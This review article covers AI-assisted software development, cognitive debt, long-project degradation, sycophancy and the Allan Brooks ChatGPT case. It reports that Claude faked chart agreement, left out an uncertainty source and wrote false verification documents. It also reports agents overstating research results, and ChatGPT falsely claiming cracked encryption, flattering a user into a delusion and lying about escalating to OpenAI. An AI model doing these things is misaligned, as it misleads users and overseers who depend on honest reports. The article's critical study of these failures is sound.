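Human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

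Percentages hide how much more code there was. Applying them to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and the 310 that took their place gives these approximate numbers:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no colleague reviewed grew ninefold. The doubling in reviewers' load appears to include these unreviewed pull requests. Without them, the same calculation shows that the number each reviewer handled rose by closer to 60%.

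A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add, especially if an AI reviewer had already pointed out the small mistakes. As with the developers who let Claude Code run without approving each step, the record shows the decision but not how much attention went into it. Reviewers had also approved half of all pull requests without comment before the order, so human review had never been as thorough as 89% coverage might suggest.

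AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on them and took about 20% longer to finish reviewing them. Human review therefore thinned across the company's code in general.

Long waits led the company to change its process. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first edit to merging. Among those with human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours. The overall figure then fell because more changes skipped human review, and late in the study the company began to approve some of them automatically. For pull requests with human comments, the figure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

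### Failure, sensible transfer or delayed cost

If thinner review had let many more bad changes through, the company should soon have had to undo or repair them. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. To look for repairs, He and colleagues checked whether developers who opened an AI-written pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository soon afterwards. Within a week, they did so 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests, but they also opened a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often. They were busier in general. The researchers estimated the remaining difference at 0.3 points, which chance could easily explain.

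This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it could have missed smaller problems. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about two percentage points, so an extra fix after two in every hundred AI-written changes would be consistent with the data. The check also misses repairs made by a colleague or made more than two weeks later. Over the whole period, bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than any other kind of work. The researchers can't tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones. AI tools also write clearer titles, which made fixes easier to count.

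Moving review to AI could have been sensible if the automated reviewers caught most of the defects people used to catch, and people concentrated on the changes where a mistake would do the most damage. The study measured neither. A wrong label on a button and a wrong amount on an invoice can each come from one line of code, so it is hard to judge a pull request's risk from its size and type. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review, and set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly.

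Problems could still appear later, because much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the study ended. The people who had requested the code could still remember what they had asked for, and few of them would have left the company. If their colleagues didn't learn how the system works because reviews were skipped, that would matter mainly when someone had to change the code later or repair it in a hurry.

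### Cognitive debt

This kind of ignorance is cognitive debt, which *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes as the erosion of a team's shared understanding. The name comes from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. A program can be well written and still carry cognitive debt if the people responsible for it no longer know how it works. Storey uses the term intent debt for the lack of a written record of a system's goals and the reasons behind it. Intent debt makes lost understanding harder to rebuild, because a newcomer can see from the code what the system does but not why.

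No single person has to understand the whole system. At the online shop, it is enough that someone who understands the delivery charges is available when they need changing.

Storey's main example is a team of students who used AI to build a product over a semester. In the eighth week they got stuck because simple changes kept breaking other parts of the program. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. The story illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence that AI was the cause, because student teams also got stuck before AI and there was no similar team without it for comparison.

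The company's output was still rising in April 2026, so it had not got stuck by then. But output is a poor test, because an agent can keep changing code that nobody on the team understands. Storey acknowledges that some practitioners think this understanding is often unnecessary, just as managers rely on engineers without following their work in detail. A manager can usually ask the engineer for an explanation, but nobody on a team with heavy cognitive debt can give one.

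Thinner review would create cognitive debt at the company only if developers understood AI-written code less well than code they wrote themselves, and colleagues lost knowledge they used to get from reviewing. If AI-written pull requests skipped human review as often as the rest, then by the end nearly three in ten pull requests contained AI-written code that no colleague had reviewed.

### Finding errors in one's own code

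In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well people understand code they have just produced. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short program unaided and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The experimenter then planted errors in the two programs and in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them. Participants did not know this test was coming.

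| Program | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written unaided | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants finished 20% faster and found 11% more errors with code they had written themselves than with code from the chatbot. With four errors in each program, that comes to about one more error found for every three people. After adjusting for the task and the participants' experience, Oertel and colleagues found that people needed 22% less time per error in their own code. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%.

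The chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming, and they then spent only 30 seconds longer looking for errors. But the share of errors they missed rose from 11.5% to 20%, and one missed error in a real product can take much more than ten minutes to deal with.

Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code. They had written both programs in the same session. A developer who returns to a program after six months will remember less of it, whoever wrote it, so the gap could shrink with time.

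The results for unseen code are more relevant to review. Participants understood the chatbot's code much better than code they had never seen, so people learn something by requesting code, judging it and fitting it into a program. A colleague who never reviews a change has no such chance to learn about it. But the experiment did not include anyone who had reviewed a program without producing it, so it can't show how much understanding a review provides. The unseen program also contained five errors instead of four.

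Each program in the experiment was a single short method, and participants used a chatbot instead of an agent. Agents may widen the gap. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, cited by Oertel and colleagues, 54 students built websites, and those who used a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. However, in a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, developers who had to extend code that others had written with AI did not find it harder to maintain.

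### Learning a new library with AI

Understanding code also depends on knowing the tools it uses. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to work on two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks required Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once, which none of the developers had used before. The assistant could write the complete solution to either task. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

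The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a difference of 17%, although 4.15 is 15% of the available points. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 100. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which required people to work out what was wrong with a piece of code, much as a reviewer does. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

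Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the AI. Twelve participants relied on it to write or debug their code, and they averaged about 33%. Another 12 asked about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote, and they averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the second group may have been more interested in learning from the start. The groups are also small, and the highest average for any one way of using it, 86%, came from only two people.

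This result is relevant to the company because its output rose most in newer repositories and among managers, many of whom had previously written little code. People working on unfamiliar code may gain the most from AI and learn the least from the work. The session took only about an hour, so the experiment cannot show whether they would catch up. Someone who uses a library every day for months may learn it despite having an assistant.

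Neither experiment followed a team or tested anyone even a day later. Together they make it plausible that developers understand AI-written code less well, but they do not show that gaps in their understanding build up over months.

### How the debt builds up in teams

The best available descriptions of that process come from people who work in software. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, most of them articles by practitioners.

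In these accounts the debt grows unnoticed because the code runs and passes its tests. AI-written code also looks polished, which makes reviewers less suspicious. As the volume grows, reviewers spend less time on each change, and review turns from a conversation between developers into a check that the code works. Deadlines add to the pressure because understanding code takes much longer than the few seconds needed to accept it. The reasons behind a decision may exist only in a session with the AI and disappear when it ends. If someone later asks an AI why the code works as it does, it may make up a convincing reason.

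The consequences appear when the system has to change. Developers avoid the parts they no longer trust, and the few people who still understand the system end up with the difficult work. One author contrasts a ten-minute repair by someone who knows the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Tavantzis and colleagues suspect that the problem can reinforce itself, because people who no longer understand their system leave more decisions to the AI and are less able to judge them.

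Much of this matches what He and colleagues measured at the company, including the growth in approvals without comment. But the accounts can't show how common the problem is. People who write articles about AI tend to hold strong views on it, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately do not count how many sources mention each point. The sources are also not fully independent. Their number peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey, a co-author of the review, published a widely read blog post. The reviewers left out articles that only repeated Storey's argument, but the others may still have borrowed from it.

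Some of the sources suggest measuring the debt with indicators such as how long a team takes to recover from a failure and how often its changes cause one. He and colleagues had no data on either. A company could also test the effect of review by choosing at random which low-risk changes a colleague reviews. Six months later, it could ask other members of the team to explain or modify the code. If they did equally well whether or not a colleague had reviewed it, human review would matter less for shared understanding than Storey and the practitioners believe.

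Practitioners recommend keeping changes small enough to review in one sitting, rotating reviewers, and merging AI-written code only when the person submitting it can explain it. One developer has set up an agent that quizzes people about the code it writes and blocks the change until they can answer. Storey warns against leaving explanations entirely to AI, because a team can then have complete documentation that nobody has thought through. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype that guides people through a system, from users' needs to design decisions, code and tests. An AI suggests stops on the tour and flags outdated ones, but people decide what matters and write the narrative.

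All of these remedies take time, which the company's reviewers lacked. Each reviewer would have had to spend about twice as long on review to give every pull request as much human attention as before.

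## How the AI's own work and behaviour change over a long project

When an AI's behaviour drifts over a long conversation, its work becomes harder to review, because how good the work was early in a project may be a poor guide to how good it is later.

### Two weeks on a physics paper

Schwartz (2026), a professor of physics at Harvard, describes in *Vibe physics* how he guided Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. Anthropic published his account on its website. The calculation concerned the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. Physicists summarise the shape of the spray in a single number, and the goal was to correct the prediction at one value of that number, where the usual approximations break down. Schwartz picked a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step.

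Claude did all the calculations and simulations, made all the charts and wrote the paper. Schwartz chose the problem, gave instructions and judged the results. He did not edit any files or paste in calculations of his own, though he allowed himself to pass on calculations by GPT and Gemini. The three models helped him draw up a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude saved the results of each task in a separate file that it could consult later.

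By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and produced a 20-page draft. The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the charts match instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch. For one chart, he had asked for a band showing the uncertainty from three sources. Claude had left out one source because it made the band too wide, and had then smoothed the curve.

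Claude also claimed to have checked things it had not. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler known results, it produced "verification" documents containing terms that were not in the paper. The most serious error was in the central formula, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. All the later results depended on that formula.

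Schwartz found these errors by having Claude write out each calculation in full and run the standard consistency checks of his field. Each check took about five minutes and exposed mistakes. He asked Claude to check again and again because it tended to stop after finding one error. He also had GPT and Gemini review the calculations. They caught many errors, but in a few cases all three models missed the same terms.

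A less expert partner could easily have missed the worst of this. Claude could carry out a consistency check once Schwartz named it, but did not know which checks to run. The wrong central formula looked so natural that Schwartz himself overlooked it at first, and then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. The final, correct chart looks similar to the faked one, so a reader would not have spotted the fake by its appearance.

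Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI, so finishing in two weeks was roughly six to eleven times faster. Nobody timed the same work done without AI, and the developers in METR's study were badly wrong about a similar comparison. But the saving would be large even if he overestimated it by a factor of two.

Schwartz's account is better evidence that errors persist than that Claude got worse over time. Claude was already skipping tasks in the first stage, where it left out half of them and reported that it was ready for the next stage. But Schwartz does describe some changes within the work. If he pressed Claude on a question for long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want, even when it could not justify that answer. It also kept returning to textbook conventions after he had made it write down the different ones that the paper used.

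### What an AI carries from one exchange to the next

Training sets the numbers inside a language model, and these usually stay fixed while people use it, so the model does not normally learn from a conversation as a colleague would. For each reply, the software gives the model a text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and any relevant files. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

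Some models accept more than a million tokens, as Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. The students they studied exchanged about 34,000 tokens with a chatbot in two weeks. At that rate, a million tokens would cover more than a year of conversation. Agents use tokens much faster, and Schwartz's project used 36 million in two weeks.

When a project outgrows the context window, the software has to delete older material or replace it with a summary (called compaction). Many chatbots also have a memory, stored notes about the user that the software adds to later conversations. An agent can keep notes in files, as Claude did for Schwartz.

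An early mistake can become a premise because the model's own replies are part of the text it works from. Suppose the retail analyst's chatbot writes in March that northern sales probably fell because a store closed, and a summary leaves out the word "probably". In May, northern sales rise, and the chatbot says the store must have reopened. That follows from the summary, so the analyst would have to go back to March to find the error.

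The way software manages context can greatly affect how well a model performs. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzle benchmark ARC. The model scored 13.3% when the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted older actions, and 38.3% when the software kept the reasoning and used compaction. When an AI seems to lose track of its work, the cause may therefore be badly designed software rather than a weak model.

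A model that keeps notes may not learn from them. The research organisation Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Their scores did not improve, and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21.

### When instructions arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects language models' accuracy. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. They then ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, using another language model to simulate the user and reveal at most one piece per message.

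In one of the maths problems, Jay needs 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. A model that is given the melting rate last may already have answered "three hours", and that answer stays in the conversation.

Models scored 39% lower on average when they received instructions in pieces rather than all at once. Their best attempts declined much less than their typical ones, but the gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Models often answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers.

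An additional experiment with GPT-4o and its smaller version shows how much harm the earlier conversation does:

| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, each message repeating the earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece at a time, then everything repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

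The final message in the last row contained the same information as the single message in the first row. The main difference was that it followed a conversation in which the model may have made mistakes, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than in the first row. This suggests that when a conversation has gone wrong, starting a new one with complete instructions works better than repeating them in the old one.

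GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became unreliable even when the instructions came in just two pieces, so the length of the conversation was not the main problem. The simulated user differed from a real one, who might say "that's wrong" after a bad answer. Laban and colleagues think real conversations are messier than their simulations and the true loss is probably larger, but they did not test this with people.

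Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models can do the tasks but misjudge what the user intends, and they report a method that substantially reduces the loss. If they are right, better handling of unclear requests could help even without a more capable model.

The 2025 percentages are out of date, because the newest models in that study, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are several generations old. In the study, stronger models lost about as large a share of their score as weaker ones, so greater general ability did not solve the problem then. Only repeating the test could show whether it has since.

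### Documents that get worse with each edit

A small amount of damage adds up when an AI edits the same document many times. Suppose each edit damages 1% of the content that is still intact. After one edit 99% is left, after two 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01%, and after 20

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818, or about 82%.

To keep 98% of the document intact through 20 edits, the AI could damage only about 0.1% each time. Someone looking at a single edit would be unlikely to notice the difference between these two rates.

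*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the damage that 19 models did to documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The models were given pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model split a charity's accounts into files by type of expense, then merged the files back into one list in date order. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, a model that made no mistakes would have returned the original document.

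The researchers wrote a program for each field to score how much of the original content had survived. A recipe with 800 grams of butter instead of 200 would lose points, while one that gave the same amount in kilograms would not. These are average scores for five of the models:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
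| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |

Gemini's final score is close to the 82% in the example, and the three best models lost about 25% on average. The loss slowed with more edits but did not stop, and GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7% after 100 edits.

These averages make the damage look steadier than it was. Most of the loss came from occasional large failures, in which a document lost at least 10 points in one pair of edits. With GPT-5.4, 14% of documents had such a failure in the first pair and 55% had one by the 20th edit. Nearly half of the documents that had no large failure in the first pair had one later, so even a careful check of only the first two edits would often have missed it.

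The better models' errors were also harder to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly changed it, and a missing page is easier to notice than a wrong figure in a table that looks complete.

Every edit took place in a new session, so a long conversation could not have confused the models. The damage passed from one edit to the next through the document. Starting a new chat should help when instructions have arrived in pieces, but it would not repair a damaged file. Keeping the original and comparing each new version with it would help more.

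Some of the test conditions were harsh. Nobody corrected the document between edits, and many of the tasks required the model to reorganise all of it. The researchers also included irrelevant documents, and leaving these out raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving the models basic tools for editing files and running code did not help, but Laban and colleagues note that they did not use the best agent software available. An agent that changes only the necessary lines and keeps earlier versions might do much less damage.

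The type of document made a large difference too. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models returned the original almost perfectly. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' 98% standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Developers' good experiences with AI may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work for an accountant or a composer.

Newer models did much better. The study's version of GPT-4o had a final score of 14.7%, while its version of GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current models may well do less damage than the models it tested.

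### More context, more agreement

Accumulated context can also make an AI more likely to tell users that they are right. Jain and colleagues asked 38 American students to replace their usual chatbot with one based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without the students' conversations as context.

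The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and in each case the forum had decided that they had. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. They tested two kinds of context, the full conversation history and a memory profile, a short description of the student drawn from that history. The changes in the table are in percentage points:

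| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Other results count against the idea that the models flattered people because they had learned about them. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised sycophancy by 5 and 9 points, about as much as the student's own history did. Researchers also found no significant link between sycophancy and how well a model understood a student's personality in the two models where they tested this. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of their larger effect.

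The researchers tested separately whether models adapted political explanations to the students' views. Conversation history alone had no significant effect on how closely students thought the explanations matched their views. When a model had correctly inferred those views, students rated the match a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale. Knowledge of the user therefore seems to matter more for this kind of sycophancy than for personal advice.

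The study compares replies with and without two weeks of context, so it cannot show whether sycophancy grows from week to week. Jain and colleagues expect it to increase with longer use. They could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may work differently from the profiles they used. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies, and its judgements matched those of the majority of human judges in 81.5% of a sample.

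GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, did not become significantly more sycophantic with either kind of context. That is encouraging, but it is only one model, and even without context it found no fault with the person in 41% of cases. The study also did not examine whether a model's agreement changes people's beliefs, as it appears to have changed Allan Brooks's.

A user who wants a second opinion could ask the same question in a new conversation with memory switched off. If the answer changes, the context probably influenced the original answer, although models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next.

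### Reports that overstate the work

Long projects usually end with the AI reporting what it has done, and the person may read little else. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a new way of training AI. Their results were compared with those of a method the models had never seen, developed by human researchers, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

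Epoch could recognise the exaggeration because it had the human method for comparison. A company that gives an agent a new problem usually has nothing to compare the result with. Similarly, someone less expert than Schwartz would have had no independent idea of what the charts should look like.

Agents can also continue in a bad direction after receiving good criticism. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. Most of the work used Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers may have favoured their own approach, but AI review tools had raised many of the same objections during the work. The agents largely failed to fix the problems, and in their final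 reports they cited the most lenient of the AI reviewers.

In other tests, agents have questioned what they were given. The AI company Prime Intellect included a slightly wrong estimate of random variation in its instructions for a task on training AI quickly. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the variation itself, and those attempts tended to be among the best. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which agents had to work out a material's properties using a simulator that sometimes left out real physics. When it did, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The newest models may therefore be better at noticing a false premise, at least when they can run an experiment to test it.

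AI agents are also completing longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 the company's agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These estimates come from OpenAI's internal measurements, and even by these estimates, agents working alone still fail at most of the longer tasks.

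In a much longer experiment, 936 agents produced 936 studies over 12 weeks and exchanged thousands of messages about them, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*. In a blind comparison, their papers scored higher than recent human papers on how well the claims matched the evidence. Agents often corrected their own preliminary claims in public. But when reviewers assessed only the text of a paper, agents frequently overstated findings of no effect and overlooked errors in their code. Running the code and checking the data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed from the text alone.

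## Allan Brooks and a false mathematical discovery

Schwartz caught Claude's errors because he knew enough physics to recognise a bad result. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, did not know enough mathematics to do the same when ChatGPT told him in May 2025 that they had found a new kind of mathematics. He believed it for about three weeks, until he described the discovery to a different chatbot.

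### Three weeks in May

The fullest account is DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman. Brooks, then 47, gave the reporters his entire ChatGPT history. They read hundreds of pages themselves and used AI to search and summarise the rest. (The Times was suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over copyright at the time.)

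Brooks had no reported history of mental illness and had used chatbots for about two years without trouble. He asked ChatGPT for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and asked whether his dog would survive eating a shepherd's pie. The answers seemed right, and his trust grew. This experience was a reasonable basis for trusting ChatGPT about recipes, but it was not evidence of the chatbot's mathematical ability.

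On 6 May, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi. The conversation moved on to physics, and he remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considers this the point where ChatGPT's tone changed from plain and accurate to flattering.

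Around midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". Brooks had not finished high school, and the chatbot listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

ChatGPT named the theory chronoarithmics. The central idea was that numbers are not fixed but can "emerge" over time, and ChatGPT suggested uses in logistics, astronomy and cryptography. When Brooks wanted proof, it first wrote real programs to break encryption. They made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success anyway. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which Brooks's lawyers wrote for his lawsuit against OpenAI, reproduces a message of 13 May in which ChatGPT told him he had cracked 1,024-bit encryption keys. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician whom the Times consulted,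 was not persuaded by the formulas or the programs. He said they mixed the precise technical meanings of terms with looser ones.

Brooks took the false success as a reason to warn people, because anyone who could break standard encryption could endanger banks and governments. ChatGPT urged him to do so and drafted the messages. He contacted the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others, but only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. The silence should have made him somewhat less confident, but ChatGPT's explanation made it seem to confirm the discovery.

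Over 21 days, Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT, an average of about 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and received more than a million in reply. He skipped meals and slept little, and his work suffered.

Clinicians disagree about what happened to him. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use was significant, because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. His therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional, but first saw him in July, after the belief had ended. Vasan knew him from the transcript, so neither clinician had examined him in May.

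### More than fifty requests for reassurance

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role play that existed only in their conversation, and it answered no. On 19 May he told it that his brother thought he was experiencing some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that he was neither manic nor delusional, and gave his requests for verification and expert opinion as one of the reasons.

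Each of these answers came from the same system, in a conversation full of its own earlier statements that the discovery was real, so they were not independent tests. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever has already happened in the scene. Starting a new chat might not have helped, because earlier that year OpenAI had given ChatGPT a memory of previous chats, which was on by default.

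Other apparent confirmations had the same origin. ChatGPT wrote the programs meant to test the theory and also reported their results. Brooks's best friend told him he might be on to something, but the friend knew the theory only from Brooks and the screenshots he sent. A real test would have been one in which ChatGPT could not hide the theory's failure. For example, someone else could have encrypted a short message with standard software and challenged Brooks to read it. The federal mathematician who asked for proof gave him a similar opportunity.

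When the experts he had written to did not reply, Brooks asked ChatGPT again whether the discovery might be a hallucination. It insisted that the work was sound. He then described the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and explained that language models can produce convincing but false narratives. Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which at first defended the discovery and then acknowledged that the story was false.

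Gemini's answer was useful even though it had only Brooks's description of the theory. Its conversation didn't contain three weeks of praise for the theory, so it could judge the claim by how unlikely it was. The Times's reporters tested whether the difference came from the brand of chatbot. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's conversation and had them write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation the excerpt came from. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both told him his breakthrough was real and encouraged him to eat.

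This suggests that the fresh start mattered more than switching to another company's chatbot, and that a new ChatGPT conversation with memory switched off might also have been sceptical. But the reporters tested the models through an API, a connection for software developers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to disordered and conspiratorial thinking in 20-turn conversations, compares APIs with the ordinary chat apps and points out that researchers almost never test the apps, although most people use them.

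A second chatbot can also make things worse. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London in which Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not. Gemini had helped Brooks when he presented the whole story in one message, but that does not make it reliable in a longer exchange. For a claim as consequential as having broken encryption, a second chatbot's opinion is best treated as a reason to consult an expert or run a test.

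### What Steven Adler found in the transcripts

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI in late 2024 after nearly four years, studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He published his analysis on 2 October 2025 in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. According to Fortune (2025), one new finding was that ChatGPT had repeatedly made false claims to Brooks about reporting the problem to OpenAI.

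After Brooks stopped believing in the discovery, he asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI's safety staff. It promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now". In another conversation, it told him that his distress had automatically set off an internal alarm and that it had also triggered one manually. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT answered that it had submitted several critical flags and that staff would review the session by hand.

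None of this was true. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* that OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot file such reports. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's insistence made even Adler, who knew the company's systems from the inside, doubt his own knowledge.

The false reports show that ChatGPT was still dishonest after the mathematical story ended. Brooks now wanted to hear that someone would investigate, and ChatGPT told him so. It also confessed that it had reinforced a narrative and failed to break a feedback loop. That is a fair description of the transcript, but Brooks was angry and had already accused it of exactly that, so the confession is not independent evidence of why it behaved as it did.

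Adler also ran OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label messages by their content, on one long conversation containing more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. They flagged these shares of its messages:

| What the classifier looked for | Messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming that the user is unique | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Excessive validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

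These figures describe one conversation, and Adler noted that the rate varied between conversations. If the same classifiers also flagged 60% of messages in ordinary, harmless conversations, they would be poor at detecting harmful ones, so the figures need a comparison. A label such as "unwavering agreement" also doesn't show whether the agreement was deserved, since an assistant helping someone with a correct proof would agree often too. But Brooks's theory was false, and an assistant that was testing it would probably not have been flagged for unwavering agreement in 86% of more than 200 messages.

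Brooks's lawyers cite the chart to argue that OpenAI had the means to detect the problem, and that its safeguards either failed or were never used on conversations like his. The classifiers' existence supports only the first claim. Whether they could have picked out Brooks among hundreds of millions of users depends on how often they raise false alarms.

### OpenAI's response and the lawsuit

Brooks reported his experience to OpenAI's customer support and at first received what looked like automated replies. A support agent eventually wrote that the case revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". OpenAI told the Times that it was working on role play and improving its models' behaviour with the help of mental health experts. In August 2025 it announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and better detection of distress.

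OpenAI had already acknowledged a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained, then withdrew it within days. Brooks asked about pi the following month, so returning to the earlier version had not removed the risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company tries to cut off conversations heading down a rabbit hole or suggest another way of looking at things, but Vasan saw no sign of this in the transcript.

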